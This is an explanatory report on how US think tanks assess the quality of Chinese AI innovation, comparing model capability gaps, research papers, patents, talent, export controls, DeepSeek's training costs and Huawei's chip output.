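# How US think tanks judge the quality of Chinese AI innovation

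## The question, the institutes and the size of the gap

Since 2024, several American research institutes have published assessments of the quality of China's innovation in artificial intelligence (AI) compared with that of the United States. Quality here means how original and influential new work is, rather than how much of it there is. US officials draw on these studies when deciding which chips China may buy and how much public money to put into research at home, and journalists quote them as verdicts on an "AI race". The institutes reach different conclusions, partly because they look at different evidence and partly because Chinese AI has changed considerably between studies.

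### The institutes and their money

Five institutes have produced much of this work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) specialises in technology and trade policy and usually argues for more government support of industrial research. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is a large foreign-policy and defence institute. Its best-known author on Chinese AI is Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is smaller and focuses on defence, and its staff often move into government and back. RAND, based in California with a large office near the Pentagon, does research under contract. Brookings, the oldest of the five, covers all areas of public policy. All five write mainly for congressional staff, federal agencies and the press.

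RAND gets most of its money from contracts with the US government. The other four depend on gifts and grants from foundations, companies and individuals. Google and Microsoft, which both sell AI and design AI chips, have given to all four. RAND and CNAS have also taken grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder worried about the dangers of AI. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. Individual studies can have their own funding. The Smith Richardson Foundation, a private foundation that supports foreign-policy research, paid for ITIF's 2024 study of Chinese AI. CSIS states that Allen's 2025 report on the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Huawei had no direct sponsor, so the money came from the institute's general funds, to which companies contribute.

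These facts do not show that a donor shaped a finding, and it isn't obvious which finding a technology company would want. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, loses sales when the US government restricts exports to China. A US company developing AI models may gain from the same restrictions, because they hold back its Chinese competitors. A report that China is about to win helps almost any US firm that wants subsidies or lighter regulation. Still, the donor lists are a reason to give more weight to evidence that outsiders can check, such as a count of papers or a test score, than to judgements based on unnamed industry sources.

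### Three questions in one

"Is China ahead in AI?" can mean at least three things: who does the most original research, who has the best models, and who gets the most use out of AI. The answers can differ, as they do in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in a Chinese state newspaper. It puts the best Chinese models about 3% behind the best American ones. It names a DeepSeek model as the most used on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. It also quotes Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, who thinks China still lags in original innovation.

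The question about research is the closest to innovation quality, and analysts usually approach it through papers, patents and researchers' careers. The question about models concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability available at the time. The capability gap is how far the best Chinese models trail the best US ones, in months or in test scores. The scores mostly come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that analysts use to compare models. A strong score need not reflect original research, because developers can reach it partly through distillation, which means training a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one.

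How widely a model is used depends on price and access as well as capability. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, while the leading US companies keep theirs closed. A Chinese model can therefore be more widely used than a more capable US one.

Older assessments tended to combine all this into one verdict. In 2019 ITIF's Center for Data Innovation gave the United States 44 points out of 100, China 32 and the European Union 24. In 2020 Rand Waltzman and colleagues at RAND concluded that the United States had a "modest" lead, which they attributed to its advantage in semiconductors. Both studies came before ChatGPT and before the United States began to restrict China's supply of AI chips.

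### The export controls

Training and running AI models takes compute, or processing power, and American companies design most of the best chips for this. US export controls limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Commerce Department issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. It restricted chips that had both high processing power and fast links to other chips, so Nvidia soon offered China versions with slower links. A second rule, on 17 October 2023, dropped the link-speed test and covered those versions too. A Chinese factory that can't buy the best machines because of the equipment controls can still make fairly advanced chips, but its yield, the share of chips that work fully, is lower.

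The US later loosened this policy. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a far stronger chip than the 2023 rule allowed, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department added the change to its rules in January 2026. An assessment from 2024 therefore describes companies that faced tighter limits on buying chips than those described in an assessment from spring 2026.

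The latest change, in November 2026, tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centres abroad, so they did not have to import them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule, which took effect on 19 November, also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The institutes disagree about how much the controls have slowed Chinese developers.

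### How far behind the models are

The usual measurements of the capability gap come from outside the five institutes. The most quoted is from Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, which put the best US model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed".

The figure rests on Arena scores. On the Arena website a user asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous chatbots and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns millions of such choices into a rating for each chatbot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464, a difference of 39. The scale resembles the one for chess ratings, on which a lead of *d* points translates into a chance of winning:

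P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With *d* = 39 this comes to 0.56. Leaving ties aside, users would prefer the American model's answer in about 56% of comparisons, a small but real advantage. The 2.7% figure (39 divided by 1,464) means very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the predictions about which answer users prefer would stay the same, but the gap would fall to 1.6%.

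In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), the top US model had more than 1,300 points and the top Chinese model fewer than 1,000. By the same formula, users would have preferred the American answer at least 85% of the time. By February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 trailed by only five points, which implies a nearly even split. The gap on this measure therefore nearly closed within two years, then widened a little.

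Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that companies can raise their Arena ranking by adapting to the platform, without a matching gain in general capability. Users also choose their own questions, and many everyday ones are too easy to show which of two strong models is better.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the gap between US and Chinese models in months. It combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and calculates how long it had been since the best US model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. The longest lag was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and the shortest was four months.

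A gap in index points can be converted into months using the rate at which the leading models improve. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. The nine-point gap can therefore be described either as nearly eight months of progress or as 6% of the Chinese score.

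Arena scores allow a rougher version of this calculation. The top US score rose by 98 points in the 13 months to March 2026, and at that pace Stanford's gap of 39 points, or 2.7%, amounts to about five months. In a field that moves this fast, a lag of several months can look tiny as a percentage.

**The choice of tests.** Much also depends on which benchmarks go into the comparison. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, the model looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier. On its own suite, CAISI (2026) found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The scores show where the difference arises:

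| Benchmark | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (not public) | Moving programs to another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
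| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's model nearly keeps up on well-known public tests, several of which leave little room for higher scores, but falls well behind on hard hacking challenges and on tasks that developers could not practise on. CAISI combined the results using a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A 400-point lead on CAISI's scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. That is a much wider gap than Arena's 56%, though the two figures measure different things.

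CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, so a reader might reasonably question its neutrality. In its favour, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to have held the model back.

The strongest challenge to the eight-month figure is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, TechInformed reported. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and behind only the two newest US models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, argued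 on this basis that China had caught up, and some analysts spoke of a gap of weeks.

That estimate depends partly on how the lag is measured. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 distinguishes three methods, which measure the lag from the nearest US model above the Chinese one, from the nearest below, or from smooth trend lines through both countries' models. Counting from the US model above gives Kimi K3 a lag of weeks, because the US models that beat it had only just appeared. Counting from GPT-5.5, which CAISI had already tested by 1 May, gives more than two months. The commentator prefers trend lines but concedes that if Kimi K3 was a sudden Chinese advance, they would hide it.

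Government testers found a larger gap in hacking skills. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 within a week of its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best US models. In a test built on 41 real flaws in browser software, the best US models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model at such tasks. The agencies gave no lag in months, and hacking is a narrow part of general capability, so these results do not refute the Artificial Analysis ranking. They suggest, however, that a high overall rank can hide large weaknesses on long, difficult tasks.

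More recent figures mostly point to a shorter lag than the seven-month average. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which include most of the leading Chinese ones, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at about 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September. Bloomberg Intelligence's average for the year before June was 10% to 15%, while Stanford's figure for one month in that period was 2.7%, so percentages from different sources are not directly comparable.

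In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model had matched one closed US model after 93 days but still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's index. The top US models have also improved. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 points on Epoch's index, 12 more than Gemini 3 Pro had a year earlier.

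Most of this evidence fits a lag of roughly three to eight months. The low end comes from general rankings and the high end from tests that developers had not seen. This estimate covers only released models, and the lag may grow. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses access to chips abroad. Its competitor Z.AI has already missed the planned November date for its next flagship model, partly because US companies have become better at preventing distillation.

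## Papers, patents and talent: ITIF's assessment

Test scores show how capable Chinese models are, but not whether the ideas behind them are new. Hodan Omaar's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (ITIF, August 2024) is part of a series on whether Chinese industries can do more than copy. Omaar calls the view that China merely copies outdated and concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before China catches up with the United States in AI, or even overtakes it. In ITIF's press release, *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* (2024), Omaar added that the United States might soon be the one copying if the trend continued.

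Omaar used three methods: case studies of two companies, interviews and a roundtable with experts, and international data on research, patents, talent and infrastructure. The experts could stay anonymous, so most of the evidence readers can check is in the case studies and the data. The experts also disagreed, for instance on whether export controls were holding China back. ITIF later explained that it had not interviewed Chinese experts for the series, partly because it wanted objective answers, and conceded that foreigners know less about what goes on inside Chinese firms.

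### The two companies

The report examines original ideas directly only in its case studies. Zhipu AI grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its model, GLM, combined two earlier American designs. Google trained BERT to predict hidden words from the text on both sides, which helps it interpret sentences. OpenAI trained GPT to predict the next word from the words before it, which helps it write. Zhipu's researchers hid parts of a text and trained GLM to fill them in, piece by piece, using the context on both sides. This training method was new, but GLM used the transformer, an architecture Google scientists introduced in 2017.

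Moonshot AI, founded in March 2023, specialised in long documents. Its chatbot Kimi could take in about 200,000 Chinese characters at its launch that October, and by March 2024 the company claimed two million. ITIF compares this with 128,000 tokens (words or characters) for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The comparison is too favourable to Moonshot, because a Chinese character and a token are different units and Google had announced a million-token version of Gemini in February 2024. Moonshot's ideas are also hard to credit to one country, since its co-founder Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and wrote two widely cited papers on language models while an intern at Google and Meta.

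ITIF chose the two companies because they were leaders, so they can't show how inventive a typical Chinese AI firm is. But it chose well. Moonshot went on to release Kimi K3, and Stanford HAI's revised *AI Index Report 2026* credits Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.AI) with three notable models each in 2025. Omaar's report also listed DeepSeek among the strongest Chinese developers five months before DeepSeek's R1 changed many American minds about Chinese AI. But Baichuan and 01.AI, two more of the five start-ups that the report put at the centre of Chinese generative AI, do not appear among the 20 organisations in Stanford HAI's chart for 2025.

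### What the counts measure

The table below compares ITIF's main figures with the nearest equivalents in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index. The count of models comes from the revised edition. The two columns often measure different things, so the differences between them do not always reflect change over time.

| | ITIF, 2024 | Stanford HAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
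| Number of papers | Generative AI, 2023: China 12,450, US 12,030 | All AI, 2024: China 17.8% of world total, US 7.3% |
| Influence of papers | Top ten organisations for highly cited generative AI research: China 1, US 5 | 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024: China 41, US 46 |
| Number of patents | Filings, 2022: China about four times the US figure | Grants, 2024: China 74% of world total, US 12% |
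| Influence of patents | Also filed abroad: China 4%, US 32% | Share of citations to AI patents, 2010–24: China 30%, US 52% |
| Notable models | 2023: China 15, US 61 | 2025: China 35, US 59 |

Paper counts measure effort, so analysts judge influence by citations, or how often later papers refer to a piece of work. ITIF ranks organisations by their highly cited research, which favours countries where a few large institutions do much of the best work. Google can make a top ten that thirty universities may all miss, even if together they produce the same amount of good research. Stanford HAI counts individual papers instead, and by that measure China is much closer to the US. Between 2021 and 2024, the number of Chinese papers among the 100 most cited rose from 33 to 41, while the US number fell from 64 to 46. A paper with authors in both countries counts once for each. Stanford HAI lists Hong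 Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024, so a combined figure for China and Hong Kong might exceed the American one.

China also leads in total citations, with 20.6% of the world's against 12.6% for the United States, partly because it publishes so many papers. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers gives about 1.2 for China and 1.7 for the United States, so the average American paper receives roughly one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese paper. This estimate is rough because the database lists no country for 39% of the papers.

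Citations have also become a worse guide to frontier work. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and only six in 2024, although they now build more than 90% of notable models. One likely reason is that they publish less of their research. In 2024 ITIF treated corporate research as a particular American strength because eight US-owned companies were among the top 20 organisations for cited generative AI research and no Chinese company was. If those American companies have since published less, that explains some of China's gain in the citation tables.

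Patent counts are easier to inflate than citations, and Omaar warns that many Chinese patents are of poor quality. As a check, the report uses the share of inventions with patent filings abroad, since filing abroad costs money and suggests that the owner expects the invention to be worth something. That share is 4% for China and 32% for the US. Chinese organisations filed four AI patents for every American one in 2022, so at those rates there would be 16 Chinese inventions with foreign filings for every 32 American ones. However, the percentages come from a 2019 World Intellectual Property Organization report, so they are older than the patent ratio. A Chinese company that sells only at home also has little reason to file abroad, however good its invention.

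Even deciding which patents concern AI is difficult. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that the US patent office's software missed more than 60% of AI patents, and that only about 40% of those it flagged were about AI. They trained a new classifier, which found 91% of the AI patents in a labelled test set and was right about 97% of those it flagged. This classifier's counts also show China overtaking the United States in annual AI patents, so China's lead in numbers is probably real.

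Stanford HAI's citation data support ITIF's view that American patents are more influential, though the table makes the difference look larger than it is. The citation shares cover patents granted since 2010, and the United States had a larger share of the older ones, which have had more time to collect citations. Inventors also mostly cite patents from their own country. The share of AI patents still uncited ten years after publication is perhaps more telling, at about 44% for Chinese patents and 19% for American ones.

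Citations between the two countries are harder to interpret. Stanford HAI finds that American filings cite Chinese patents far more often than Chinese filings cite American ones, but Fang and colleagues conclude that Chinese inventors rely more on frontier American knowledge than the other way round. American filings may cite more partly because US law requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier work they know of, which lengthens their citation lists. Fang and colleagues also found that private Chinese firms cite patents from universities and state-owned companies more readily than those of other private firms, which counts against the common suspicion that the state sector patents mainly to meet targets.

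For talent, ITIF relied on MacroPolo, a think tank that traced researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to the countries where they took their first degrees. China produced 47% of these top-tier researchers in 2022, up from 29% in 2019. It produced 26% of the most elite 2%, just behind the United States with 28%. But only 28% of top-tier researchers worked in China in 2022, so many of those it had educated were doing their research elsewhere, often in the United States. The share working in China matters more for innovation there, and it had risen faster, from 11% in 2019. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, but its data leave out people working in China, so they can't show how many stayed there or returned.

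The count of notable models comes from Epoch AI, whose staff choose models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. A breakthrough counts the same as a modest improvement. Successive editions of the AI Index seem to show China catching up quickly. The US led by 61 to 15 in 2023 and by 40 to 15 in 2024, according to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026). The US lead for 2025 was 50 to 30 in the first edition of the latest Index and is 59 to 35 in the revised edition.

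China's count of notable AI models appears to have doubled in a year because of how the records are kept. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list, and the first edition of the 2026 Index states that releases fell in every major region in 2025. China must therefore have had more than 30 notable models in 2024 on the updated list, compared with 15 in the earlier edition. The United States still leads by about 1.7 to 1, but these editions can't show how fast its lead has shrunk.

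### From the counts to the forecast

Two years after the report, the US has lost most of its lead in highly cited papers but still leads in patent influence and notable models. Omaar's expectation that China would catch up has therefore held up fairly well. But most of the report's comparisons covered a single year, so they can't show how fast a gap is closing. The main evidence on the speed of China's progress in models came from SuperCLUE, a benchmark that tests models in Chinese on tasks such as reasoning, coding and role play.

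In April 2024 the best US model on SuperCLUE scored 79 and the best Chinese models scored 73. In June the scores were 81 and 77, so the gap had fallen from six points to four. Because the scores are rounded to whole numbers, the true narrowing could have been anything from almost nothing to four points. Some models also scored lower in June than in April. GPT-4 and one version of GPT-4 Turbo each lost two points and Google's small Gemma-7B lost six, while Baichuan2-13B lost none. Either the questions had changed or the scores were noisy, and a two-point change in the gap is too small to distinguish from these shifts.

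Comparing Chinese models with a US model included in both tests is more informative. The version of GPT-4 Turbo released on 9 April beat the best Chinese models by four points in April but trailed the best one by two in June. No Chinese model had matched it in April, and five did in June, so several Chinese companies had made real progress. But the best US model's lead over that version of GPT-4 Turbo also grew, from two points to six. Relative to GPT-4 Turbo, the best Chinese score had risen six points in two months and the best US score had risen four.

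Extending that line would have given parity by October 2024, but ITIF sensibly did not do so. The gap jumps as companies release models, so a test a few weeks earlier or later might have included one country's new model and missed the other's. Two readings are enough to support a claim that Chinese models were close behind in Chinese in mid-2024, but not to predict when, or whether, the gap would close. Omaar cites an analyst who thought the gap had also been wider in 2023, which adds a little evidence that it was narrowing. A test in Chinese probably favours Chinese developers, so their models may have been further behind in English. Later measurements support the direction of the forecast, but the best Chinese models still trail by several months.

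The forecast also depends on money and chips, where ITIF's own figures were less favourable to China. Between 2014 and 2024 investors put about $605 billion into American AI companies and $86 billion into Chinese ones. Omaar argues that state funds make up part of the difference, and cites an estimate of $184 billion in government venture capital between 2000 and 2023, under a broad definition of AI. The gap in private investment has since grown. Stanford HAI puts US private investment in 2025 at 23 times China's, but cautions that this probably understates what China spends. On chips, Omaar cites a study which found that 17 of 20 Chinese language models were built with Nvidia hardware. Omaar expects China to get round this dependence, and argues that export controls have spurred Chinese firms to develop their own technology.

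The prediction that catching up is "only a matter of time" is also very hard to prove wrong, because it has no date and doesn't define catching up. It suits the report's recommendations, which include doubling the research tax credit and avoiding overly strict export controls.

### AI among other industries

In September 2024, three weeks after the AI study, ITIF published a summary of the whole series, *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries*. It rates ten industries by their distance from the world leaders and their pace of progress. AI is "near" the leaders, alongside robotics, quantum technology and displays. Nuclear power is ahead, electric vehicles are level and the other four industries lag. ITIF rates China's progress in AI as "rapid", but it gives eight of the ten industries that rating. One of the two exceptions is semiconductors, the industry whose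 supplies the AI forecast depends on. ITIF rates it among the weakest of the ten, lagging the leaders and making only modest progress.

ITIF is more cautious about timing in the summary than in the AI press release. It expects Chinese firms to equal or surpass Western ones in many industries "within a decade or so", and states that predicting future technology was not the goal. ITIF also scored a sample of Chinese companies from 1 (a pure copier) to 10 (clearly ahead of the world's best). Zhipu got 8. The average was 6, a score ITIF describes as perhaps two years behind with some original work. These scores are ITIF's own judgements, so they add little independent support to its verdict on AI.

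ITIF found similar patterns in all the industries it studied and thinks they probably hold for most others that trade globally. Scott Kennedy, who studies Chinese business at CSIS, is more doubtful. In *The Power of Innovation*, Kennedy (2026) expects China's results to keep varying by industry, because the same domestic strengths and weaknesses meet very different global markets. Kennedy classes pharmaceuticals and electric vehicles as successes, and commercial aircraft and advanced semiconductors as failures. ITIF agrees that China is weak in advanced chips. The executive summary of Kennedy's study mentions AI only as one of several technologies in which commercial firms have probably helped the Chinese military, which concerns how AI is used, not how original it is. The Smith Richardson Foundation was the main funder of both studies, so funding is unlikely to explain their differences.

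## Technical papers, chips and copying: CSIS and CNAS

Gregory Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (CSIS, March 2025) looks closely at one AI developer, DeepSeek, and one chip designer, Huawei, whereas ITIF judged Chinese AI mainly from national totals. Allen makes 21 judgements. Those on DeepSeek's methods rest largely on the company's public technical papers. Many of those on Huawei's chips rest on press reports or unnamed industry and government sources, so readers have to take the figures on trust.

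Allen concluded that DeepSeek's innovations were real and that some were new. US firms were still ahead, but in Allen's view by "a year or two" at most, and even very strict controls were unlikely to extend the lead.

### DeepSeek's ideas and their cost

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, some commentators dismissed its results as Chinese propaganda. Allen answered that Western researchers had made the same methods work. In a heading, he wrote that they had succeeded "in all cases", but in the text below it he mentions only some of the results. Even so, it is very unlikely that DeepSeek made up all of its results.

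Nearly all the innovations were ways of getting more out of limited compute. DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, is a "mixture of experts", which means it sends each piece of text through only a few of its many specialised parts. This saves computation, but the chips have to exchange a lot of data, and DeepSeek was using Nvidia's H800, a chip made for China with slower links between chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote some of the chips' instructions in PTX, a language one level below the CUDA software that most AI developers rely on. Allen describes such work as extremely difficult and rarely attempted.

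It is harder to establish how much of this was original. Allen says that US firms had already discovered some of the techniques and kept them secret, and that others were new, but doesn't say which. Replication can show that a method works, but not who had it first. The better evidence of originality is that US companies were adapting DeepSeek's techniques for their own use, which they would hardly need to do if they already had them. Allen also notes that DeepSeek's team seems to have studied almost entirely in China, so its ideas are easier than Moonshot's to credit to one country.

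Allen sees DeepSeek's gain in efficiency as part of an existing trend. Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year, so a more efficient model was to be expected, though it was a surprise that a Chinese company built it. Allen thinks DeepSeek's models were broadly comparable to OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out four to seven months before R1.

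DeepSeek's paper on V3 reported 2,788,000 chip-hours of training. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that gives the figure that startled investors:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

The $5.576 million covers only the final, successful run, as DeepSeek made clear. It leaves out the hundreds of earlier experiments, the further training that turned V3 into R1, and the cost of running the models for users. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times as much. It also estimated that they had 10,000 H800s, among other chips. If that is right, the final run would have occupied those H800s for less than 12 days, or about 3% of a year. The $5.576 million is good evidence that the training run was efficient, but not that a newcomer could match DeepSeek for $6 million.

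### The dispute over export controls

John Villasenor drew a different lesson in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after R1. Villasenor argued that companies with plenty of chips have little reason to use them efficiently, whereas a shortage forces Chinese engineers to find better methods. Villasenor expected China to have both the chips and the methods once it can make advanced chips of its own. Villasenor added that Chinese companies could already smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and recommended investment and light regulation at home instead. ITIF had made a similar case against the controls in 2024. A RAND commentary, *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), rejected the idea that the controls had backfired and called for smarter controls.

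Allen accepts that the controls steered DeepSeek towards techniques that suit the H800, but gives three reasons for keeping them.

One explanation for DeepSeek's efficiency is that every leading AI company already wanted efficiency, because it saves money. High-Flyer was tuning its computers for fast trading before the export controls existed. Readers can check this history, and DeepSeek's place on the earlier trend supports the explanation. Villasenor, however, claims that scarcity makes engineers try harder. To test that, an analyst would have to compare how fast efficiency improved at Chinese and American labs before and after October 2022, but American labs keep most of their training figures secret.

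Allen also argues that China might already be ahead if it had been able to buy chips freely, which nobody can observe. He points to China's earlier strength in patents, cited papers and data-centre spending, but ITIF's figures show that patent counts are a poor measure of quality. Statements from Chinese executives are more useful. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, and that Chinese firms needed two to four times the computing power to get the same results. This is good evidence that the ban set Chinese firms back, but it doesn't show by how many months.

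The third argument is that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so a chip kept from China went to another customer, usually an American one. This argument is the easiest to check because chip suppliers discuss their capacity publicly. In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders quote the head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, who said advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. They also report that SK Hynix, the largest maker of the fast memory used in AI chips, had sold its whole output for 2026. The argument fits the first year of the controls less well, because Nvidia's sales to China that year exceeded $9 billion, including large numbers of H800s and similar chips, so the rule freed few chips for American buyers.

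That first year also limits what either side can conclude from DeepSeek. US officials had expected Nvidia to need years to design a chip that complied with the 2022 rule, but Nvidia adapted its existing designs, in one case by blowing tiny fuses on finished chips to slow their links. DeepSeek could therefore buy H800s legally until October 2023. V3 shows what a strong team could do under a rule that still allowed such sales, so it is poor evidence about the effects of a strict rule.

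In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his Senate testimony of December 2025, Allen said that without the controls it was "possible, perhaps even likely" that the first cluster of a million AI chips would be in China. He also compared chips with solar cells and electric cars, where China advanced quickly although the United States applied no export controls. On this view, Chinese ambition doesn't depend on American restrictions.

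Allen concedes that American pressure strengthened that ambition. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work on replacing American technology, before any significant controls applied to the company. But the ambition to replace foreign equipment does not guarantee the ability to do it. Allen warns senators against using anecdotes to make confident claims about what would have happened under another policy, a caution that also applies to the million-chip cluster.

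### How many chips Huawei can make

Allen saw Huawei as a greater threat to the American lead than DeepSeek, because methods spread easily and chips don't. Huawei designs the Ascend 910C, and SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, manufactures it. Allen's sources expected SMIC to process 50,000 suitable silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025. Each wafer holds about 80 dies, the small rectangles of circuitry that go into chips, and about 20% of them work fully. A 910C needs two dies, and about 75% of the chips survive packaging, the step that joins the dies to their memory. If Huawei's AI chips took all of SMIC's capacity:

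50,000 × 80 × 0.20 = 800,000 working dies a month

800,000 ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 300,000 chips a month

That comes to 3.6 million a year. Allen's own calculation ends at 400,000 a month, before subtracting packaging losses. The estimate depends heavily on yield. The Financial Times had reported a yield of 40%, which would double the output, but Allen's sources insisted it was 20%. The estimate is also an upper limit, because SMIC has other customers and Huawei needs the same production lines for its phones.

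Egan and Sanders cite two forecasts for 2026. SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 910Cs, and Bloomberg expected 600,000 plus 100,000 of a newer model, the 910D. These totals are between a twelfth and a fifth of the ceiling. Both forecasts date from around the start of the year, so they can't show how many chips Huawei made. SemiAnalysis thought a shortage of fast memory would limit production. Allen had noted that Huawei's memory supply was uncertain, but the calculation leaves it out, and memory may well be a tighter limit than wafers.

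Allen also predicted that China would have "millions" of Ascend chips within a year or two. Officials told him that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than two million dies from TSMC, enough for about 750,000 chips after packaging. Adding Bloomberg's forecast gives about 1.45 million, plus whatever SMIC made in 2025. Some of the forecast chips may contain the stockpiled dies, which would lower the total, but the prediction could still narrowly come true.

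CNAS's analysts objected to the H200 sales because of these numbers. The January 2026 rule capped exports of each chip at half of its American sales. Egan and Sanders estimated that this would let China buy the equivalent of 890,000 H200s, more than twice the 390,000 that its own factories would produce that year. They thought this was enough to train models as good as the best American ones, and that the rule's safeguards were almost unenforceable. Actual deliveries may fall short of the cap, since Chinese customs officials had reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country. Egan and Sanders also conceded that the American lead in compute would still widen if US capacity kept tripling each year while exports stayed fixed.

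### Compute against algorithms

The case for the controls assumes that compute largely decides who leads. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which is a reason to qualify that assumption. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An H100 or H800 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The 20,000 such chips that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek in early 2025 could therefore complete a run of that size in about five months. A leading Chinese lab that is short of chips can still complete such a run, though it would be slow and expensive.

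Kaplan nonetheless ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In *Red Lines* (2026), Daniel Remler of CNAS cites an estimate that the United States would have more than ten times China's compute if it exported no advanced chips. With equal labour and a tenfold advantage in research compute, American software would improve about 2.8 times as fast as China's (10^0.45). The exponents are uncertain, but in this model chips can matter a great deal even if algorithms bring most of the gains.

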